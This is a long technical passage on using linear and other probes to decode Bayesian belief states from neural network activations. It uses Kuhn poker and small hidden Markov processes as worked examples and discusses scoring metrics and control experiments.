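The weights v(s) are the same for every history, so the probability of any future event is linear in the belief state b. If a network's activations encode b linearly, a linear probe can recover all of these probabilities, as well as expected quantities such as equity. The proof concerns only the belief state and does not establish that a trained network computes b or stores it linearly.

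The condition on the state is also demanding, because it must include everything the players' strategies depend on. Player 1 in Kuhn poker never opens with a bet when holding Q, but calls a bet with it two-thirds of the time when a = 1/3, so the state must include the stage of the betting. It must also include playing style. Kamel and colleagues used training games in which each simulated player had its own randomly chosen settings for seven traits, including how often to bluff and how willingly to call.

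The Kuhn population in which half the players use a = 0 and half use a = 1/3 shows the problem with leaving out style. A player 2 who has just been dealt Q assigns probability 1/2 each to the opponent holding J or K. The chance of an opening bet is 1/3 if the opponent is new, but 2/3 if an earlier hand has revealed that the opponent uses a = 1/3. The belief about the cards is the same in both cases, so no fixed set of weights on that belief can give both probabilities.

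Adding style to the state solves the problem. The state now has four combinations of card and style. An opponent with a = 0 never bets, while one with a = 1/3 bets with probability 1/3 when holding J and always bets when holding K. Weighting these probabilities by the belief over all four combinations gives a betting probability of 1/3 for the new opponent and 2/3 for the known one.

The player's own cards belong in the state for the same reason. Player 2's equity in Kuhn poker is 0 with J, the probability that player 1 has J with Q, and 1 with K. No single weighted sum of player 2's card and the probabilities for player 1's card gives all three values, because the weight on the probability of J has to change with player 2's card. So a linear probe for equity would fail even if a network represented its own card and the opponent's range exactly, but in separate parts of its activations. A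 weighted sum works if there is a separate probability for each of the six possible deals.

One study gives some reason to expect separate storage. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would have taken 10. The activations settled at about 10 dimensions. Early in training, the networks favoured separate storage even when the processes were linked and storing them separately made predictions worse.

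In poker, a network that stored its beliefs about the opponent's card and style separately would lose information. Suppose player 2 holds Q and a new opponent from the mixed population checks. After the check, the probability that player 1 holds K is 3/8, and the probability that player 1 uses a = 1/3 is 1/4. Multiplying the two gives a 9% chance that both are true. The correct probability is zero, because a player with a = 1/3 always bets K.

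### Probabilities or log-odds

A network could store a belief as probabilities or as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule turns into addition:

log [P(c | a) / P(c′ | a)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(a | c) / P(a | c′)]

The last term is the *log-odds update*. In Kuhn poker, player 1 bets K three times as often as J whenever *a* is above zero, so when player 2 holds Q, a bet adds log 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds that player 1 holds K rather than J. (All logarithms here are natural.) Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so it seems plausible that the network would add up evidence.

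Kamel and colleagues illustrate their linearity result with two coins of different bias, one of which produces a sequence of tosses. They suppose that the network stores the log-odds of the two coins along one direction, and that each toss moves the activation along it. The result itself, however, is linear in probabilities. The difference is easy to see if one coin lands heads 80% of the time, the other 20%, and both are equally likely at the start:

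| Heads minus tails so far | Log-odds of the 80% coin | Probability of the 80% coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Each extra head adds the same amount to the log-odds but less and less to the probability. The chance of heads next is linear in the probability, as the result requires, and cannot exceed 0.8. Kamel and colleagues also treat the network's final scores for the next token as linear in the stored log-odds, which can hold only approximately. A linear readout that was correct after one head would put the chance of another at 91% after three heads in a row, instead of 79%. To get both right, the network would need a nonlinear step between the stored log-odds and the final scores.

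Experiments have found both codings. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found probability coding in small transformers trained on rolls of one of three biased dice. In the middle layers, the activation was close to a weighted average of three vectors, one for each die, and the weights tracked the posterior probabilities. When the researchers replaced the weights with arbitrary ones, the predictions moved toward the corresponding mixture of dice.

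Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found behaviour that fits log-odds coding. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B examples of a persona's answers and also steered it by adding a vector to its activations. Within a limited range, each unit of steering strength shifted the log-odds of a persona-matching answer by a roughly constant amount, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve.

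Linear regression onto the probabilities suits probability coding. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to look for belief states. A logistic probe suits log-odds coding because it passes a weighted sum of the activations through an S-shaped function to get a probability. For more than two hands, the equivalent is a softmax probe, which computes a score for each hand and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

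A probe of the wrong form can still score well. Suppose a network stores the coins' log-odds perfectly, and a researcher fits a linear regression from them to the probabilities, weighting every position from three more tails to three more heads equally. The regression explains 96% of the variance, but it predicts 69% after one extra head, where the correct probability is 80%, and an impossible 106% after three, where it is 98%. A logistic probe on perfectly stored probabilities makes the opposite errors, predicting 86% after one extra head and 95% after three. Plotting the errors against the true belief would reveal either mismatch, but the overall score might not.

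The coding also affects which beliefs lie between two others, which matters when researchers edit activations. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows that a straight path in a model's final activations, and therefore in log-odds, is generally curved in probabilities. For example, one belief might give three poker hands probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and another might give them 0.1%, 9.9% and 90%. The second hand is at 9.9% at the midpoint in probabilities but 62% at the midpoint in log-odds, because each of the other hands has a probability of only 0.1% in one of the beliefs.

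In card games, log-odds targets are infinite when they compare a possible hand with one that has probability zero, such as a hand that contains a visible card. The same happens in Kuhn poker at a = 1/3 when a check rules out K. A researcher can limit log-odds targets to pairs of hands that are both still possible, or fit a softmax probe, which needs only probabilities as labels.

Some networks fit neither coding. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 tiny transformers on a task in which one or two clues point to a hidden cause. After attention had combined the clues, the direction that carried the belief showed which way the evidence pointed, but not whether one clue or two supported it. The final normalisation step, which rescales the activation, supplied most of the extra strength for the second clue. A linear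 probe for log-odds applied just after attention would have missed the difference between one clue and two, although the network later used it.

A network's representations of beliefs can also lie along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined how its activations varied with the mean. Linear probes classified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for other means close to those two. In poker, a probe fitted to small changes in the range might likewise fail after a large bet, even if the network had updated its belief correctly.

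## Fitting the probe, and networks where the exact belief is known

A researcher can fit the probe after computing a reference belief and choosing what to decode. In poker, a poor fit is hard to interpret because the network, the probe or the strategy assumed for the opponent could be the cause. Researchers have therefore tried the method on small artificial processes without opponents, where a short program can compute the exact belief at every step.

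### The procedure

In the linear regression that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, each activation *a* gets a label *b*, the belief state that theory prescribes for the record up to that point. Least squares then finds the matrix W and the constant vector k that make

b ≈ Wa + k

as accurate as possible. Finally, the researcher tests this map on records left out of the fit.

In poker, the records held out for testing should be whole hands. Two positions in the same hand share their cards and most of their betting, so fitting the probe on one and testing it on the other would make it look better than it is. The game also has to be large enough. With 64 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels on up to 65 different records. Player 2's first decision in Kuhn poker arises in only six ways (three cards times two actions), so a perfect fit there would not be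 evidence that the network represents the belief, and there would be no new records to test the probe on.

The label and the activation must also be based on the same part of the record. A transformer's activation at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the activation just before a bet should be paired with the belief before the bet. Activations also contain a lot of information about the current token. In the dice experiments of Yan and colleagues, the identity of the die and the latest roll together explained at least 97.5% of the variance in the activations at the end of a long sequence. A poker researcher could avoid confusing information about the token with information about the belief by fitting the probe at only one kind of token, such as the opponent's bets.

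The right layer is harder to guess, so researchers usually try all of them. The type of probe depends on whether the network is likely to store probabilities or log-odds.

### Labelling with the posterior or with the card

A researcher can label each activation with the computed posterior or with the card the opponent actually held. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, training on either kind of label produces the same predictions.

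With card labels, the usual training objective is cross-entropy, which penalises the probe for giving the actual card a low probability. If the probe gives card *c* the probability q(c | a), its average penalty at activation *a* is

−Σ P(c | a) log q(c | a)

This is smallest when q(c | a) = P(c | a), the true frequency of card *c* among all records that produce that activation. With posterior labels, least squares pushes the probe toward the average posterior over those records. Because the record determines the activation, this average is also P(c | a), provided the researcher computed the posteriors using the opponent's actual strategy.

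A posterior label gives the exact probability under an assumed strategy, so if that strategy is wrong, the probe learns the wrong belief. A card label avoids that risk but is noisier, because it records a single random draw. If the opponent holds J a quarter of the time, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,900 hands.

The probe can do the inference itself with either kind of label. Suppose a network in Kuhn poker stores player 2's card and player 1's action but never combines them, and player 1 uses the equilibrium with a = 1/3. The card and the action determine the posterior, so when player 2 holds Q and sees a bet, a nonlinear probe will output the correct 25% probability that player 1 holds J, even though the network never computed it.

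A linear probe does much worse. The best linear regression on the same two facts gives J a probability of 45% after the bet. After a check it gives 59%, but the correct answer is 100%. The regression fails because a bet makes J less likely when player 2 holds Q but more likely when player 2 holds K, and a weighted sum has to give the bet the same effect whichever card player 2 holds.

Even a linear probe could give the right probabilities when the network has done no inference. If the activations had a separate direction for every combination of card and action, the probe could learn the probability for each combination itself.

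### A process with three hidden states

In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Their model, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has a different most likely symbol, which it emits 85% of the time.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking the three states are equally likely, then sees an A, the preferred symbol of the first state. The observer's probabilities for the three states become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A would raise the first probability to 97%. If the second symbol is a B instead, the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%, because the process may have moved to the second state or one of the symbols may have been atypical.

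Three probabilities that sum to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself, because every new symbol applies one of the same three updates to the whole set of earlier beliefs. Mess3 is a demanding test because a probe is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern by accident.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols, without giving it the hidden states or the beliefs. They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the exact beliefs. The decoded points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

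Several controls support this result. The researchers fitted the regression on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, repeating this 1,000 times. The error was about the same as in the full fit. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation had the wrong label, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal therefore did not come merely from projecting 64 dimensions onto two. It also emerged gradually during training, and better predictions of the next symbol were associated with more accurate beliefs.

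Mess3 is an easier case, however, because the probabilities of the next symbol determine the whole belief, so any network that predicts well must contain that information. The experiment shows that the belief can be recovered linearly, but not that the network keeps any part of it that the next prediction doesn't need.

### Beliefs that the next prediction does not need

The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out which bits are random. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. For example, an observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both expect 0 and 1 with equal probability, but only the second observer will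 be able to predict the bit after that.

Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but succeeded when they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. Distances between pairs of decoded beliefs had an R² of 0.95 with distances between the true beliefs, but only 0.31 with distances between next-bit forecasts. The network had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later predictions.

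Joining the layers also gives the probe more freedom to fit the data. RRXOR allows fewer than 1,300 different sequences of up to ten bits, and the four layers together supply 256 numbers for each one. The paper reports the shuffled and held-out tests only for Mess3, so the RRXOR result is less well supported.

Poker has many beliefs of this kind. Two ranges can imply the same chance of a call now but different cards at the showdown. A network that predicts one action at a time may discard this difference before its last layer, and a researcher who probed only that layer could wrongly conclude that the network had no such belief.

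Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found another reason to check several places. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention handles all the earlier symbols in parallel. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they found that attention instead added up a separate correction for each symbol:

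P(s) + Σ [P(s | symbol i) − P(s)]

Each correction is calculated as if its symbol were the only one. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and two independent clues, each of which alone would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 75%. Adding the corrections gives 50% + 25% + 25% = 100%, but Bayes' rule gives 90%.

The Mess3 activations therefore formed a fractal with the wrong shape after attention. The MLP, the component that processes each position separately, then turned it into the correct one. A probe placed between the two components would find a distorted belief, even though the network represents the correct one after the MLP.

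The same theory explains how much influence old symbols have. In one version of Mess3, each step back multiplied a symbol's influence by 0.55, because the hidden state might have changed since. An opponent's cards do not change during a hand, so an early bet need not lose influence over time. But the meaning of a bet depends on the actions before it, and a sum of separate corrections cannot take that into account. Poker networks probably need later layers to combine the evidence.

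Trained networks have also been found to store beliefs linearly, but good prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They tested only whether the beliefs are present in their own networks, not whether the networks carry out Bayesian updates.

A Hold'em range also has far more independent probabilities than a 64-number residual stream can store separately. Shai and colleagues expect networks trained on realistic board games to compress their beliefs, and a poker network might do the same by storing only the ways betting usually shifts a range.

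### Several hidden facts at once

A network can compress its beliefs by storing a separate belief about each fact. In 2026 experiments with five hidden processes, Shai and colleagues used a separate linear regression to recover the belief about each process. To find where the network stored each belief, they varied the symbols from one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed. After training, the main directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular.

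Networks with 480 dimensions, about twice what the joint belief needed, also stored the beliefs separately, so a shortage of space was not the reason. When the researchers linked the beliefs by replacing many of the symbols with random ones, the networks still tended to store them separately at first, but later expanded into more dimensions.

In a poker network, separate probes for the opponent's cards and playing style could both succeed even if the network had lost the connection between them. Detecting that loss would require a joint probe, which might give different results early and late in training.

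### Networks that match the exact posterior

Researchers can also test a network's predictions directly against Bayes' rule, without a probe. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with too many possible rules to memorise. They then compared the uncertainty of each network's predictions, measured in bits, with that of the exact Bayesian predictions.

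In one task, a secret rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 different outputs. The network receives the pairs one at a time and predicts each output before it appears. Every output already shown is ruled out and the rest remain equally likely, so the correct uncertainty starts at log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and falls with each pair. Essentially the same calculation gives the card-only posterior. The uncertainty of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by an average of 0.003 bits.

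The other main task was closer to reading an opponent's actions, because the network had to combine a series of uncertain clues. Each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, which was described at the start. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, but rose to 0.013 bits on sequences 1.5 times as long and 0.029 bits on those 2.5 times as long. A similar loss of accuracy would be worth checking for in poker hands with unusually long betting.

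Two different distributions can have the same uncertainty, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. At the length used in training, the distributions differed by an average of about 2% of the total probability. A network of the same size without attention was off by 0.4 bits.

These results show that a small transformer can learn nearly exact inference. They do not by themselves locate a belief inside the network, because a network could produce the right predictions in other ways. The researchers also used linear probes to read the amount of uncertainty from the network's activations. They found that the MLPs improved the probes' accuracy the most, while attention mainly brought in the relevant information. This fits what Piotrowski and colleagues saw in Mess3.

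The near-perfect inference of these networks makes good inference in poker plausible, but the conditions differed in two important ways. The networks received the rules of each hidden Markov model as part of the input, whereas a poker network has to learn how its opponents play. The researchers could also generate unlimited sequences that covered the whole task, but poker records may contain few examples of the actions that reveal the most.

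### Beliefs in ordinary text

Few realistic datasets come with an exact posterior. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* creates one that does by adding a hidden variable to ordinary prose. A language model generated 400,000 short documents while the experimenter steered it along one of eight directions in its activations. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The experimenter could compute the probability of each token under each direction, and therefore the exact posterior at every token.

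A smaller transformer then learned to predict the text without being told about the directions. A linear probe on its activations explained 49% of the variance in the posterior and correctly identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact posterior. So the network had learned to track the hidden variable, though far from perfectly.

In a control experiment, the experimenter trained another network on text with the same eight directions, but let the active direction jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbour. On the original documents, this network's activations explained 41% of the variance, compared with 49% for the original network. Most of the original network's score therefore came from recognising a direction in the recent text, and knowledge of the ring added only 8 points. Before the first change of direction, when the ring is irrelevant,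 the two networks did equally well.

A poker researcher could run a similar control by training a second network on the same deals with different betting strategies. If a probe could decode the posterior for the original players almost as well from this network, a high score on the first network would be weak evidence that it had learned how its own opponents play.

For an existing language model, the posterior is usually unknown. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B, Google's language model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs over three or more possibilities would. The search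 produced 13 candidates.

The shape alone can mislead because of what Levinson calls a *tiling artifact*. A poker network might have three features, one each for an opponent's weak, medium and strong hands. If each feature just switches on in its own situations, the three together can cover a triangle even though the network never represents a mixture such as "60% weak, 30% medium, 10% strong."

Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test for points near the corners or in the interior, and two passed for both. None of the three control groups made from random features passed. The steering results were less decisive, because the control groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Only one candidate, apparently related to grammatical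 person, both passed the prediction test and scored above all the controls on steering, and it passed the prediction test only near the corners.

The evidence for beliefs in Gemma is therefore preliminary. It is also much weaker than the evidence from Mess3, because nobody knows what the correct beliefs for Gemma would be. Poker lies between these cases. Its cards and rules are known exactly, and so are the correct beliefs when the opponents are scripted.

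Even an accurate representation of uncertainty may have little effect on what a model does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found a direction in several language models that tracked their uncertainty about the next token. Removing this direction from Pythia-410M disrupted the tracking but did not specifically impair how well the model updated on examples in its prompt. They suggest that the representation of uncertainty is spread across the network.

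### Networks trained for reward

All the networks so far learned to predict symbols. A network that learns to win at cards is trained on rewards instead, and it needs beliefs only to the extent that they help it get more reward. The main experiments on such networks used *recurrent networks*, which read one input at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained such networks to predict future reward in tasks taken from experiments on mice. A drink arrived 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, but in one version it did not arrive 10% of the time. The correct belief assigned probabilities to 25 hidden states, which represented the phase of the trial and the time elapsed.

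When the researchers used the exact beliefs as labels, a linear regression explained 61% of the variance in those beliefs in the task where the drink always came and 67% in the other task, compared with about 40% for untrained networks. When they used the true hidden states as labels, the probe scored close to the exact belief, which has the highest possible average score. Training for reward had therefore made the networks' memory more belief-like, although it never required them to report a belief.

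However, networks with only two memory units also predicted reward well, though they contained much less information about the 25 states. Expected reward in this task is a single weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so a network can learn that sum without learning the full belief.

When the drink always comes, a wait of more than 2.8 seconds is impossible, so Bayes' rule gives no belief for it. The same problem arises with bets that an equilibrium strategy never makes. The networks trained on this version of the task varied in how long their memory took to return to its resting state after such a wait, but all of them took longer than any network trained with missing drinks. If poker networks behave similarly, their decoded beliefs after a bet they have never encountered could vary between training runs, and a researcher would need to compare several networks to find out whether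 this happens.

Lambrechts and colleagues asked whether networks perform better when their memory contains more information about the belief. They measured *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that a network's memory contains about the exact belief. In one task, an agent reads a sign at the start of a corridor, walks to the far end and turns left or right to find a treasure. It can succeed reliably only if it remembers the sign.

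Across five types of recurrent network and all stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82 in a corridor of length 50. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information earned the maximum reward, and the best networks had about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits. The correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, in a longer corridor, a corridor with random movements, and two tasks about climbing a mountain in poor visibility.

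These correlations don't show that the belief caused the higher reward, because mutual information and reward both increase during training. Mutual information also doesn't measure the form in which the memory stores a belief. Like a very flexible probe, it would give a high score to a network that had only kept the observations needed to compute the belief.

A second experiment shows more about what training keeps. The researchers added hidden variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the memory came to contain more information about the useful variables and less about the useless ones. With four useless variables, the trained memory still contained more bits about them than about the useful ones, because there was more to know about them. The change over training was therefore a better guide to what training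 keeps than the final total.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared recurrent networks with ideal Bayesian agents state by state. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and four tasks in which the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each short episode had new hidden settings, so the network had to learn about them as it went. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents.

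To compare the internal states, the researchers trained a nonlinear map from the network's memory to the state of the ideal agent. They then let the ideal agent continue from the mapped state and checked whether it produced the same output as the network. This worked well in almost all the tasks. The reverse map, from the ideal agent's state to the network's memory, was sometimes much less accurate.

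A likely reason is that the networks stored more information than the task required. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave an ideal agent in the same state, because only the number of heads and tails matters. A recurrent network may still store the two sequences differently. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks often had memories that mapped well onto the ideal agent's states, so similar states were convincing evidence only when the behaviour also matched.

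### What to expect from a network trained to win at cards

Both studies suggest that a network trained to win at cards will contain information about its opponents' hands, at least when that information affects the best action. Lambrechts and colleagues' findings suggest that the network will hold this information selectively, and will hold more of it as it gets stronger.

Kuhn poker can be used to test this, because player 2's best response to a bet depends on the probability that player 1 holds J if player 2 has Q, but not if player 2 has J or K. A network trained to win against opponents who bluff at different rates should therefore track that probability when it holds Q, but doing so would help little at this decision when it holds J or K. For a network trained to predict complete records, including the cards at the showdown, tracking the probability would help whenever a showdown was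 possible.

Mikulik and colleagues' results suggest that a researcher should be able to decode the ideal belief from a fully trained network, but may not be able to reconstruct its activations from that belief. Two sequences of bets might lead to the same range and still produce different activations. The difference would not be evidence against the network having the right belief, as long as a probe recovered the same range from both.

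Their prediction is less certain for self-play, where the opponent's strategy changes whenever the network does, because the hidden settings in their tasks came from a fixed distribution. An early version of the network might have accurate beliefs about opponents that a later version no longer faces. Probing should therefore use the posterior for opponents from the same stage of training, especially if play is still changing.

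DeepStack showed that winning may not require a range for the opponent. A transformer also doesn't have to carry a summary of the betting forward, as a recurrent network must. If a probe finds no belief at one position in a poker-playing transformer, the network may still compute what it needs when it has to act.

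## Scoring the agreement and ruling out cheaper explanations

A fitted probe turns each activation into an equity or a range, which the researcher then scores against the theoretical belief. Several common scores can be high even if the network has learned nothing from the betting. The researcher can find out what a score misses by applying it to a prediction with a known fault. The card-only posterior works well for this because it leaves out the opponent's actions. The examples below use the Kuhn equilibrium with a = 1/3, in which player 1 bets J a third of the time, never bets Q and always bets K. They all concern player 2's belief just after player 1's first action.

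### Correlation and R²

Equity is a single number, so researchers usually score it by correlation or R², as Kamel and colleagues did. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, whatever its slope. Suppose a probe predicts 45% when the true equity is 0%, 55% when it is 100%, and values in proportion between them. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the true equity, although most of them are far off.

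R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true equity. The same probe has an R² of only 0.19. Some papers use R² to mean the squared correlation, which would be 1 here, so the formula is worth checking.

A more serious weakness is that both scores can be high for a probe that ignores the actions. Card-only equity is 0 when player 2 holds J, 1/2 with Q and 1 with K. Strategy-aware equity is the same with J and K, but with Q it is 1/4 after a bet and 1 after a check. Over all deals, the two equities have a correlation of 0.894 and an R² of 0.80, so a probe could reach these scores by computing only card-only equity.

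A probe could even adjust for the betting in the wrong direction and still score well. Suppose it is right about J and K, but with Q it predicts 60% equity after a bet and 30% after a check. Its correlation with the true equity is still 0.79, and its R² is 0.61.

Scoring only the hands where player 2 holds Q makes the fault obvious. On those hands, the backwards probe has a correlation of −1. The card-only prediction is constant, so its correlation is undefined and its R² is zero.

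### Comparing whole ranges

Three scores are common for comparing a decoded range *q* with the theoretical range *p*:

Total variation = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ p(c) log₂ [p(c) / q(c)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m is the average of p and q

The table applies them to the card-only posterior when player 2 holds Q.

| Player 1's action | How often | True P(J) | Card-only P(J) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | KL |
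|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.049 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Check | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.311 bits | 1 bit |
| Average | | | | 0.33 | 0.14 bits | 0.46 bits |

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two ranges assign to any event, so a value of 0.02 means that they differ by at most two percentage points on any event, such as the opponent having a pair. However, it counts a drop from 1% to 0% the same as a drop from 50% to 49%, although the first wrongly rules out a hand.

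KL divergence is infinite if the decoded range gives zero probability to a hand that the theoretical range includes, so one bad record can dominate the average. It also depends on the order of the two ranges. After the check, it is 1 bit with the theoretical range as *p*, but infinite if the ranges are swapped. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit.

None of the three accounts for how similar two hands are. They penalize mistaking a pair of kings for a pair of queens as much as mistaking it for a seven and a two. A researcher who considers the first mistake less serious can add up the probabilities within groups of similar hands before scoring.

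### The gap in bits

KL divergence has one advantage over the other two, which is that it is directly related to the cross-entropy used to train many probes. For a given record, the probe's expected penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ p(c) log₂ q(c) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) + Σ p(c) log₂ [p(c) / q(c)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of the true posterior, the uncertainty that remains even with perfect reasoning. The second is the KL divergence. Averaging over records and rearranging gives

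cross-entropy − entropy left in the true posterior = average KL divergence

*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) gives the general version, which applies to every *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the gap is the squared distance between the two distributions.

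In Kuhn poker, the card-only posterior always leaves two equally likely cards, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. The true posterior's entropy averages 0 bits when player 2 holds J, 0.54 with Q and 0.81 with K, or 0.45 overall. The card-only posterior therefore misses 0.55 bits of information per decision, more than half of the original 1 bit, even though the equity computed from it has an R² of 0.80.

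The formula is also useful for human games, where nobody knows the true posterior. If a researcher tests two probes on the same records, the unknown entropy is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their cross-entropies. That difference shows how much closer one probe is to the true posterior, but not how far either is from it.

A cross-entropy is hard to interpret by itself. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) recommend dividing it by the score of the best predictor that ignores its input. That baseline is too easy to beat in poker, because it ignores even player 2's own card and would score 1.58 bits in Kuhn poker. A better baseline is the posterior given only that card, which scores 1 bit. The ideal score is 0.45 bits, so a probe that scores 0.7 bits has captured just over half of the information in the betting.

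### Why calibration is not enough

A probe is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the hands it gives a 70% chance, 70% should turn out to be the opponent's. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a calibrated predictor can still be useless, and the card-only posterior nearly is. When player 2 holds Q, it always gives J a 50% chance, and player 1 does hold J in half of those deals.

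A badly calibrated probe can be much more informative than the card-only posterior. Suppose a probe doubles the correct log-odds, so that it gives J a 10% chance after a bet instead of 25%. When player 2 holds Q, this probe falls short of the correct posterior by an average of 0.09 bits, compared with 0.46 for the card-only posterior. Halving its log-odds would correct it completely. Ferrer and Ramos therefore recommend calibration measures for finding such faults and proper scoring rules for judging overall quality.

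### Holding the player's cards fixed

A score meant to detect whether the network learns from the betting should compare hands in which the player has the same cards. This is easy in Kuhn poker. In Hold'em, few recorded hands have the same private cards and the same full board, but a researcher can use a simulator to replay one deal with different betting and check how the decoded belief changes.

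Alternatively, the researcher can subtract the card-only prediction from both the decoded and the theoretical value before scoring. In Kuhn poker, when player 2 holds Q, the new target is −1/4 after a bet and +1/2 after a check. With J or K, it is zero. The card-only prediction then has an R² of zero over all deals, and the backwards probe's R² falls from 0.61 to −0.96.

Comparing the probe's score directly with the card-only score can understate what the network represents. If a layer keeps the shift in the range caused by the betting but discards the player's own cards, its activations might score worse than the card-only prediction, even though they contain what the researcher is looking for. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solve this problem by training two probes, one on the baseline and the activations together, and the other on the baseline and a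 string of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates how many bits the activations add to the baseline.

Ordinary probing of RoBERTa, a language model, suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Probing with the word itself as the baseline showed that only the information already available from the word had faded. In a poker network, an equity score that declines with depth could likewise mean that later layers are discarding information about the player's own cards while keeping what the betting revealed.

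For a range, a good baseline is the log probability of each hand still possible, calculated from the cards alone. Bayes' rule adds evidence to log-odds, so a softmax probe given these log probabilities needs the activations only for the evidence from the betting.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Even if a probe decodes the effect of the betting, its success may come from something other than the network's training. A first check is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with the same layers but random parameters. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, and varied how clearly the visible symbols revealed the state. All the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. X then fitted linear probes for the exact beliefs to the trained networks, to untrained ones and to a plain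 list of the last four symbols. The table gives the R² for the trained networks and the KL divergence (lower is better) for all three.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | R², trained | KL, trained | KL, untrained | KL, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

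The trained networks reached an R² of 0.925, but the untrained networks did about as well and the list of symbols did better, so the score is not strong evidence. Training did help on another test, in the moderate case. X sorted the activations into four groups and estimated how often the process moved between them, and the estimates from the trained networks were closer to the true frequencies than those from the untrained ones.

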